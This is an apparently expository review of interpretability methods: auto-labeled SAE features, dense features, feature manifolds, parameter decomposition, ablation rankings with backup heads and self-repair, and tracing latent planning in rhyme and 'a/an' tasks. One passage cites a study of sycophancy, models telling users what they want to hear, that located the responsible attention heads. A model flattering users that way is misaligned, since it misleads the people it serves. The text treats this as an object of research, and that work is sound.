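Researchers can rank a thousand attention heads with a single score, but a model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an SAE dictionary can hold millions of features whose purpose nobody knows in advance. To find the relevant ones, researchers usually search *auto-labels*, short descriptions that a language model writes based on the texts that activate a neuron or feature most strongly. This method selects components by a surface criterion, and it involves several cut-offs before the search begins.

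### From activations to labels

The method dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it for SAE features:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and mark the tokens on which it fires.
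3. Ask a language model to describe what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Score the label by asking a language model to use it to predict which new excerpts activate the feature.

Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features. Other pipelines use fewer excerpts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses at most ten per feature, all from the top of the feature's activation range, and scores each label on five activating texts mixed with five random ones. The random texts make this test easy to pass. For example, the label "sports" could pass for a feature that fires only on tennis serves, because few random texts are about sports.

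Each step can exclude something.

| Cut-off | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Sample of text | Features that never fire in the sample |
| Length of excerpts | Patterns that extend over longer passages |
| Strongest examples only | Whatever a component does at lower activations |
| Minimum label score | Components whose firing is hard to describe |
| Maximum firing rate | Features that are active on many tokens |
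| Search terms | Components whose labels use different words |

The choice of text matters a lot for rare features. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in their sample, so there was nothing to label. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A feature for a rare behavior might therefore have no label because the sample contained no example of that behavior.

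Requiring a minimum score for how well a label predicts a feature's activation can exclude features that are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. Its label scored 0.6 for predicting when it activates, where guessing would score 0.5. Features whose labels predicted activation less well tended to have slightly more interpretable effects on the output.

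These scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, then repeated the scoring with a new random draw of excerpts. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. The average score hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only the average would not have noticed. Paraphrasing a label made much less difference on most of the methods, which suggests that the instability comes more from the choice of excerpts than from the wording of the labels.

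A feature with a plausible label may not do what the label suggests. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found mismatches between features' labels, the texts that activated them, and the effects of steering with them. One layer had five features related to coffee, and it was unclear how their roles differed.

### Below the strongest activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations. They set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and recorded the change on every image in a standard test set. Their measure of impact, $I(x)$, averages the neuron's effects on accuracy and on loss for image $x$. They then ordered the $N$ images by how strongly they activated the neuron and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

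$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |I(x_j)|}$$

If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Images, from the strongest activation down | Average share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images each mattered about nine times as much as an average image, but together they accounted for almost none of the neuron's impact. One well-known labeling method uses only those 15. The measure somewhat exaggerates the importance of weak activations because it adds up absolute values, which means many tiny changes in either direction can make a large total. The figures also do not apply directly to SAE features, which are exactly zero, and so have no effect, on most text.

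Weak activations can also mean something different from strong ones. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, similarly found that a language model neuron's activations for different concepts tended to fall in largely separate ranges. Editing only the range for one concept damaged other abilities much less than masking the whole neuron did.

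A neuron's strongest examples can all be about one subject even when the neuron fires just as often on another. Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 texts about sports, with an average activation of 6, and on 10,000 about law, with an average of 3. Within each subject, the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The ten strongest examples will all have activations of around 9 or more, which is six standard deviations above the average for law. The chance that even one of them is about law is less than one in 10,000.

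Sampling from the whole range would reveal both topics, but Paulo and colleagues found that labels made this way could be too broad to mean much. They also found that labels based on top examples were specific but failed to predict weaker activations.

Another option is to give each neuron several labels. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, used language models to split a neuron's description into simple conditions and group similar ones. They found 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron on average in the layers they studied of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The exact numbers depend on how finely the method divides meanings. The method also starts from texts with high activations, so it would miss the law texts in the example above.

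### Features that fire too often

SAEs are supposed to produce features that are rarely active, but some features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers suspected that these *dense features* were artifacts of training, and some added penalties to remove them. An early study of GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), found dense features that tracked position in the text. But it also found pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and suggested that these pairs were a symptom of failed optimization.

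In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features come from the SAE or from the model. They removed the directions of all the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's internal states and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse features, another SAE trained on the remainder learned many dense ones. The model's own states therefore contain signals that are active much of the time.

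The opposite pairs occur because an SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

Some of the dense features tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others promoted words that begin with a particular letter. Two other kinds are especially hard to label from the texts that activate them:

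- **Features whose meaning depends on the text.** One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered with this pair, an AI judge compared the result with examples of what the features had fired on. It could not tell which feature the result matched in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 71% when they came from others.
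- **Features that affect confidence.** One pair writes in directions that have little direct effect on any word's score. Ablating it made the model's predictions more concentrated on a few words, mostly by changing how the model normalizes the residual stream. A score based on direct logit contributions, such as LOCOS, would probably miss this pair as well.

A model could use either kind of signal in behavior that matters for safety, though there is no evidence here that it does. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they think some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Discarding all dense features would remove real signals along with any noise.

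### One curve, hundreds of labels

SAEs can also divide a single representation into many features. Suppose a model represents the day of the year as a position on a circle, so that December 31 is next to January 1. Two numbers can specify any position. An SAE with four features, pointing up, down, left and right, could reconstruct every date exactly by combining two at a time.

But SAE training rewards using fewer features at once. If only one of *n* evenly spaced features can be active, the average share of the squared length that the SAE fails to reconstruct is

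$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} .$$

| Number of features | Share not reconstructed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.6% |
| 365 | 0.0025% |

More features always help, so a large enough dictionary could have one for each day of the year. Labels such as "March 14" and "March 15" might be accurate, but none would describe the time of year. The model could calculate the date a week later by rotating the circle about 7 degrees. In terms of features, this one operation would look like 365 separate connections. Someone who ablated a single feature would see an effect on only one date.

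*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a circle can slightly reduce their error by dividing the circle up in this way. It warns that they may do this instead of learning rarer features. That would be a problem for audits, because auditors are often looking for something rare.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves like this in Llama-3.1-8B for days, colors, temperatures and other concepts. Moving the model's state along a curve changed its answers smoothly, so the curves affect what the model does. The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs, which needed many more features to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the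 decade. The researchers compare the features to a population code.

To find such groups without knowing the concept beforehand, they fitted a model of which features fire together:

$$\log p(a) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} a_i a_j$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of a pattern of activity *a*, in which $a_i$ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. $b_i$ accounts for how often feature *i* fires. $w_{ij}$ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as features for "March 14" and "March 15" would. Grouping features with strong connections of either kind recovered the curves for temperature and color, and revealed an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things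 blur the groups.

### Features the model may not use

An SAE is trained to describe a model's internal states efficiently, and the units of that description may not match the units that the model computes with. Splitting a curve is one example of this problem.

For example, a model might represent a text's language (English or French) and its tone (formal or casual), and later layers might use the two separately. An SAE with four features could learn English, French, formal and casual, but two would be active on every text. It could instead learn "formal English", "casual English", "formal French" and "casual French", with only one active at a time. Training favors the second set because fewer features are active at once, even though no part of the model uses those combinations.

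An SAE can also find features in activity that later layers don't use. Suppose ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. The neurons' activity also varies in nine other directions. Features along those directions could have sensible labels because they depend on the input, but they would not affect the output. A researcher would have to look at the next layer to tell them apart from the useful direction.

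The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it. It cites an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the units the model itself uses.

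### What sparse features have made possible

Despite these problems, SAE features and similar tools have helped researchers find mechanisms that other methods had missed. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. The researchers first tried patching and probing without looking at features, and made little progress. They later realized that they had been training probes for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly.

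The researchers started with two features they noticed on one prompt. One fired when a line had about 35 to 55 characters, and the other when it had about 45 to 65. They then plotted every feature's average activity against the character count, much as neuroscientists plot tuning curves, and found ten with smooth peaks that together covered the range. These features traced a curve that occupied six dimensions of the residual stream. Changing the model's position on this curve changed where the model started new lines.

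A single narrow feature can therefore lead researchers to the whole representation, but the researchers in this case still had to recognize that the ten features were related and study the curve directly. Gurnee and colleagues write that features break a model into many small pieces and interactions, which adds a "complexity tax" to the explanation. Describing the curve simplifies the explanation, but it takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that do not lie on an obvious numerical scale.

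Other evidence suggests that many features are real. Paulo and colleagues found that the effects of steering with trained SAE features were easier to describe than the effects of steering with random ones. Patching a few well-chosen neurons can also have large effects, sometimes changing a model's answer. This is partly because researchers choose neurons likely to have large effects, so these results are weak evidence of how many other neurons contribute.

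### Choosing parts by causal importance

Researchers can instead select features by their effect on the output. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected the 100 features in each SAE whose removal did the most damage. It still labeled them using texts on which they fired, with up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of their activation range. Its tests included harder examples, in which the feature was inactive but a similar one fired.

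*Circuit Insights* (2025) changes how features are labeled. It samples texts from 20 levels of activation, shows the labeling model only the input tokens that caused the feature to fire, and highlights the output tokens that the feature influenced. This could produce a useful label for the "reputation" feature, but the method still describes features from an existing dictionary.

Parameter decomposition avoids dictionaries of activations altogether by dividing up the model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Apart from a small remainder, they write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

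$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part reads from one direction, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. A separate network estimates each part's causal importance, $g_c$, for every token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). The method multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and checks that the model's output stays nearly the same. An essential part must therefore stay fully on, while an unnecessary one can be set anywhere from off to fully on.

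During training, the method chooses some of these numbers at random and others to disrupt the output. This discourages the method from splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces. If it split the date circle into 365 parts and marked only one as important for each date, switching the other 364 back on would distort the output.

The number of parts in use seemed to depend more on the model than on the size of the dictionary. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when eight times as many parts were available, whereas the number of features that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries.

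The method also found a mechanism spread over several attention heads. One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so a standard search for previous-token heads would select it. But a single pair of parts, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated most of that attention in each head.

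There are still reasons to doubt that these parts are the model's true units. When limited to the parts with importance above 0.1, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 11% of its training. A long enough search still found combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts that broke the model. Repeating the method from a different random start gave noticeably different parts, while transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent.

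The labels improve on the usual kind but still depend heavily on when a part is active. To label each part, a language model reads 30 random excerpts in which the part's importance exceeds 0.1, along with lists of the tokens the part responds to and the tokens the model under study predicts there. "Active" therefore means that the part matters to the output, and the excerpts are not limited to those where its importance is highest.

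Bushnaq and colleagues labeled only the 10,000 parts that were active most often. This model had about 10,000 parts in use, so the cut-off excluded little, but it could exclude many rarely active parts in a larger model. The labels also missed some simple patterns. Two parts were active mainly on the tokens just after the first token of a text, but their labels did not mention position. The labeling model had received excerpts and lists of tokens, but not where in the text each excerpt came from.

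## Components ranked by removing them one at a time

Researchers can ablate each component in turn and rank the components by how far the score of the right answer falls. This can find components that surface criteria miss. For example, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), reports an attention head that ablation revealed but measures of attention did not.

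Removing a component only shows what the rest of the model can't do without it. If another component can do the same job, removing the first may have no measurable effect.

### Two heads and one answer

Suppose heads A and B can each contribute 3 logits to an answer, and the output takes the larger of the two contributions. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other still contributes 3. Removing both lowers the answer's logit by 3. A ranking by single removals would put both heads at the bottom, next to heads that do nothing.

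Now suppose the two heads raise the answer's logit by 3 only if both work, perhaps because A finds the name that B copies. Removing either head, or both, lowers the logit by 3. The ranking finds both heads, but their individual effects add up to 6, twice the joint effect.

If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the costs of removing each head and $\Delta_{AB}$ is the cost of removing both, the interaction between them is

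$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B .$$

| How the heads combine | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_{AB}$ | $I_{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output takes the larger | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Both are necessary | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Each adds 1.5 independently | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Single removals understate the heads' joint importance when the interaction is positive and overstate it when the interaction is negative.

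Some papers call heads "redundant" when their interaction is negative, which is confusing because heads that can replace each other have a positive interaction. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a particle-physics classifier, calls two heads strongly redundant because removing both lowered the score by 0.732, while the separate drops added up to 2.244. Removing one of the heads alone must have lowered the score by at least 1.122, so removing the other as well undid some of the damage. *Gotta Catch them all* similarly concludes that six sycophancy heads compensate for one another, because removing all six did only 17% to 24% as much damage as the separate removals added together. If the heads were backups for one another, removing them all would do more damage than that sum, so they more likely depend on one another or partly cancel out.

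### Backup heads

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, where three *name-mover heads* attend to "Mary" and copy it. Wang and colleagues removed all three at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

After the removal, they searched the model for heads that directly affected the output and selected the eight with the largest effects. Only four of these *backup name movers* had behaved much like name movers before the removal. Of the other four, two had copied both names equally and two had copied "John".

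A standard test of the circuit would not have revealed that these heads were missing. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out the backups and the heads that make the right answer less likely. Run by itself, this circuit came within 0.1 logits of the full model's score, closer than the larger circuit that included both groups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the compensation more closely. In their version of the test, removing the three name movers reduced the model's preference for "Mary" from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone. Removing the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their normal values lowered the preference by a further 0.57 logits, so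 the change in the backups causes some of the recovery.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery after the name movers are removed to two heads that normally lower the score of the name that the name movers copy. Without the name movers, these heads attend less to the name and suppress it less.

In principle, a backup can be impossible to detect in the intact model. Suppose head C writes nothing while head A works but supplies 3 logits when A fails, and head D never writes anything. While A works, C and D have the same output, and removing either has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that such a pair can also have identical gradients, so no score based only on output, removal effect and gradient can distinguish them.

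The purpose of a search determines whether missing C matters. An explanation of the model's normal behavior can leave C out, because C plays no part in how the model normally produces the answer. But if a developer removed A to stop a harmful behavior, the behavior would continue.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

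The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. It replaced each layer's output with outputs from other prompts, then compared the drop in the answer's score with the layer's direct contribution to that score. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, and MLP layers that had been lowering the score of the most likely token lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly contributed 2 logits would lower the score by only about 0.6 logits.

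McGrath and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to withstand the removal of their more important components. If so, ranking components by removing them tends to place the most important ones too low. In a loose parallel, Barrett and colleagues report that image classifiers that generalize to new images withstand the removal of neurons better than those that have memorized their training images.

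Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text across several families of models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} ,$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits but removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

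Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head. The repair was usually incomplete, though sometimes the model did better without the head.

Normalization accounts for part of the effect. Before the final step, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states it would never normally reach. But when Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed in GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of that increase has another cause.

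Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Even if the model makes up for 70% of a head's 2-logit effect, the remaining 0.6 logits is much larger than a typical head's effect. This argument is good when a head has a large effect and the repair is partial, but it doesn't help with borderline heads or when other components take over almost completely.

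### Many small contributions

Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about scores that record only whether the answer changed also applies to removing components one at a time. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models given an image that contradicts what they learned in training, such as a picture of a blue banana. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promoted the answer learned in training. Removing all of them together changed the answer on many examples, but in 85.5% of those cases, no head changed the answer when removed alone.

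Removing one of these heads still reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so they are not simply backups, and a researcher who measured logits instead of changed answers could have found them. The pattern also depends on the model. In PaliGemma 3B, the equivalent figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Even with a finer measure, a short list can leave out much of the mechanism. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) removed each of a model's 448 heads in turn to see which ones supported a shortcut based on names. The top ten accounted for 29% of the total supporting effect and the top 20 for 44%, so a study of the top 20 would leave out more than half of that effect.

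### When the task changes

A ranking of components applies to the task on which researchers measured it, and a model may use the same components differently on other tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested this by keeping the facts in a prompt the same and changing only the question. Each prompt stated which arrows existed between three points. One question was whether there was a path from A to B to C, and another was whether an arrow went directly from A to C.

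In each of five models, the researchers followed three heads and one later point in the residual stream. They shifted one head's output slightly and measured how the later heads and the point in the residual stream responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct arrow more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. It also reduced the first head's influence on the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

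What a head responds to can change even more. In another experiment, researchers asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B whether one of two facts was true. They then added a vector to the models' internal states that made both answer about the other fact, although the written question stayed the same. In one Gemma head, this edit reduced the response to fact 1 from 81.6 to 8.4 and raised the response to fact 2 from 6.5 to 83.5, measured by the mean squared change in the head's output. Describing this head as responding to fact 1 would therefore be accurate when the model answers about one fact but not the other.

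Restoring this head's original output reversed only about 1% of the change in the model's answer. Most heads in the later layers had switched to the other fact too, so the rest could probably still produce the new answer. This head would look unimportant if judged by its individual effect, even though it had almost completely changed what it responded to.

This shows that heads' roles can change between tasks, but it is weaker evidence that their ranking changes. The researchers also replaced each head's output with its average under the path and direct-arrow questions. They treated the three heads' effects on each question as a vector and measured the angle between the two vectors, which is zero if the heads' relative importance is unchanged. The angle was between 1 and 13 degrees in the four models they tested, but three heads are too few to show how a full ranking would change.

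Other studies give mixed results. Gao and Gao's circuit had to grow when they replaced arbitrary labels with real words. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the ranking carried over to new problems and related tasks, though the effect sizes differed.

A head can also keep its place in the ranking from one task to another while attending to different kinds of tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks tested. One of them put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

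### Searching for heads that work together

Researchers can find positive interactions by removing heads in groups, as Gema and colleagues did with up to 50 LOCOS heads. The hard part is choosing the groups. A model with 1,000 heads has

$$\binom{1000}{2} = 499{,}500 \text{ pairs} \quad \text{and} \quad \binom{1000}{5} \approx 8.25 \text{ trillion sets of five.}$$

At 1,000 tests per second, testing every pair of heads would take about eight minutes, and testing every set of five would take about 261 years. Choosing groups only from the heads that rank highest when removed one at a time avoids this search, but it excludes heads that have no effect when removed alone, such as five heads that help a model plan rhymes.

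Testing every combination is possible for a small set of heads. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit. They measured how much restoring each head helped, given every combination of the other nine.

| Head | Effect with the other nine removed | Effect in the most favorable combination |
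|---|---|---|
| Name mover 10.0 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| Name mover 9.9 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

Restoring heads one at a time would therefore have missed two of the three name movers. Name movers rely on other heads to direct their attention away from "John", so restoring one by itself helps little. The last column somewhat exaggerates their importance, because it gives the best of 512 results for each head. Testing every subset also quickly becomes impractical, since the full circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

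An approach that takes less compute is to search twice, once by removing parts and once by restoring them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, removal finds connections that are all necessary ("AND"), and restoration finds those that can replace one another ("OR").

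Many automated searches use only removal, and permanently discard any part whose removal does no harm. In the example where the output takes the larger of two values, such a search would discard whichever of A and B it tested first, then find that the other was essential. Chen and colleagues found that circuits varied less between repeated searches when they combined the two methods.

They also found that removing one OR connection had little effect. That result is partly circular, because they had labeled connections "OR" when the removal search failed to find them. Better evidence is that nearly all the OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function.

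Testing each head by both removing and restoring it takes only about twice as much computation as either test alone, but it can still miss heads. Suppose an answer appears whenever at least two of three heads work. Removing any one head changes nothing because the other two are enough. Restoring any one head to a model that lacks all three also changes nothing, so the combined search would miss all three.

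Gradients are cheaper still. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each head, so researchers can estimate the cost of removing every head at once:

$$\hat{\Delta}_h = (a_h - \bar{a}_h) \cdot \nabla_{a_h} F$$

Here $a_h$ is the head's output, $\bar{a}_h$ is the average that would replace it, and $F$ is the score of the right answer. The estimate assumes that the effect of a tiny change scales linearly, which fails for backups. If A supplies 3 logits, B supplies 2.9, and the output takes the larger, the estimated effect is 3 for A and 0 for B, but removing A would lower the output by only 0.1. If the model instead adds the two and caps the total at 3, a tiny change to either has no effect, so the estimate is 0 for both.

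Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backups once researchers know some of the main heads. It measures the effect of removing each candidate before and after removing those heads, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. In the example where A and B each supply 3 logits, the effect of removing B grows from 0 to 3 logits once A is gone.

They tested whether this method could pick out the eight known backups from the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that were not name movers. The score below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

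| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Three gradient methods | 0.581 to 0.665 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

The method needs 284 evaluations for these heads, while testing every pair would need 9,870. But it finds backups only for the heads that researchers remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. For several mechanisms, they also compared the method's rankings with direct measurements of how much each head compensated. Agreement was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

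Gong and colleagues also applied the completeness test from Wang and colleagues to a circuit without backups. When they removed the name movers, the circuit's score and the full model's score changed by amounts that differed by 0.47. This gap fell to 0.24 when they added the eight heads their method ranked highest to the circuit, but stayed at about 0.50 when they added eight random heads. Heads chosen by another method reduced the gap to 0.18, even though removing them matched the effect of removing the real backups less closely. A circuit can therefore do better on this test with heads that are less like the ones it lacks.

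Removing larger groups catches more interactions but makes the results harder to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divided models' heads into groups and removed the whole group associated with induction. In Pythia-2.8B, this group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads to form a separate control group, so the control shared 222 heads with the induction group. In GPT-2-large, removing a group of 184 heads eliminated the behavior under study but also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which indicates severe general damage.

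## Planning features identified by the planned word

Language models produce one token at a time, but sometimes the right token depends on a word that comes later. Researchers call it *latent planning* when a model chooses the later word first, without mentioning it in its output. To study it, they have to find the features that represent the plan among millions of others. Most studies look for features that represent the later word itself. Researchers have found real plans this way, but the method only works if they know the word and the model has a recognizable feature for it.

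### A rhyme chosen before its line

In the best-known example, from a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The researchers expected the model to improvise by writing a sensible line and finding a rhyme at the end. They traced the features that led to "rabbit" with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

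When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The "rabbit" features also activated features associated with comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70% of the new lines ended with the corresponding word. After a first line about clouds and rain, for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

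These features do not seem specific to planning. The "green" feature fires on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. A researcher can therefore easily find this kind of plan by label, by looking for the final word's feature at an earlier position.

But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not have planned the other poems, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words. The study could not distinguish these explanations, so the model may have planned more of the poems than the method detected.

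### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding information about a future word inside a model is not enough to show that it plans. They require a representation of the word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce the word more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

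If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its future outputs perfectly, although the task requires no planning. A model might also complete "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" and already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". This representation may well cause the model to write "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

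Hanna and Ameisen also tested an earlier claim that probes can reveal plans. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Then they trained probes on the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. In Llama-3-8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of a possible 1 in nearly every layer.

To check whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced the last token's state in every layer with its state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The models could still have used information from earlier tokens, which the patch did not change. However, the sentences showed little sign of backward planning. For example, one model introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals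 could be small and curious.

### "A" or "an"

In their main test, Hanna and Ameisen had five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Of the 458 descriptions in the data set, 105 required "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

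The researchers used transcoders, with 163,840 features per layer, to trace what led to each model's choice. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote words starting with "acc", and these activated features that promote "an".

To find such features in every example, they wrote an automatic rule. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active on the prompt's last token and meets at least one of these conditions:

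- It raises the score of the planned word, or of the beginning of that word.
- The planned word appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most.

The condition about texts is a surface criterion. The other concerns what the feature writes, but it also requires a match with the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen report that the rule selected features similar to those they had found by hand. This is weak evidence that the rule finds every planning feature, because they had searched by hand for the same kind of feature.

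The selected features did affect the models' answers. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made that choice less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying their activations by five often corrected the mistake, while boosting random features did not help. These changes had little effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default and need a plan only to override it.

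The "accountant" feature must promote "an" through later features as well as any direct effect it has. When the researchers changed the planning features again but kept all the other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, so much of the effect must pass through later features.

Small models sometimes failed even when they had the relevant knowledge. In another task, models had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with the right verb and number. Small models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog", which shows that they could subtract but did not use the answer to choose the verb.

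### Plans the rule did not find

The same approach worked less well on other tasks. In the dog problems, features for the answer "1" were more common than features for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the models lacked features for larger numbers or the transcoders had missed them.

In the Spanish task, models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). Some of the relevant features fired on the English word, so a search for "pulpo" would have missed them. The researchers expanded the rule to accept the word in either language but still found few planning features, and changing those they found had little effect. The models were also worse at this task, so they may have planned less.

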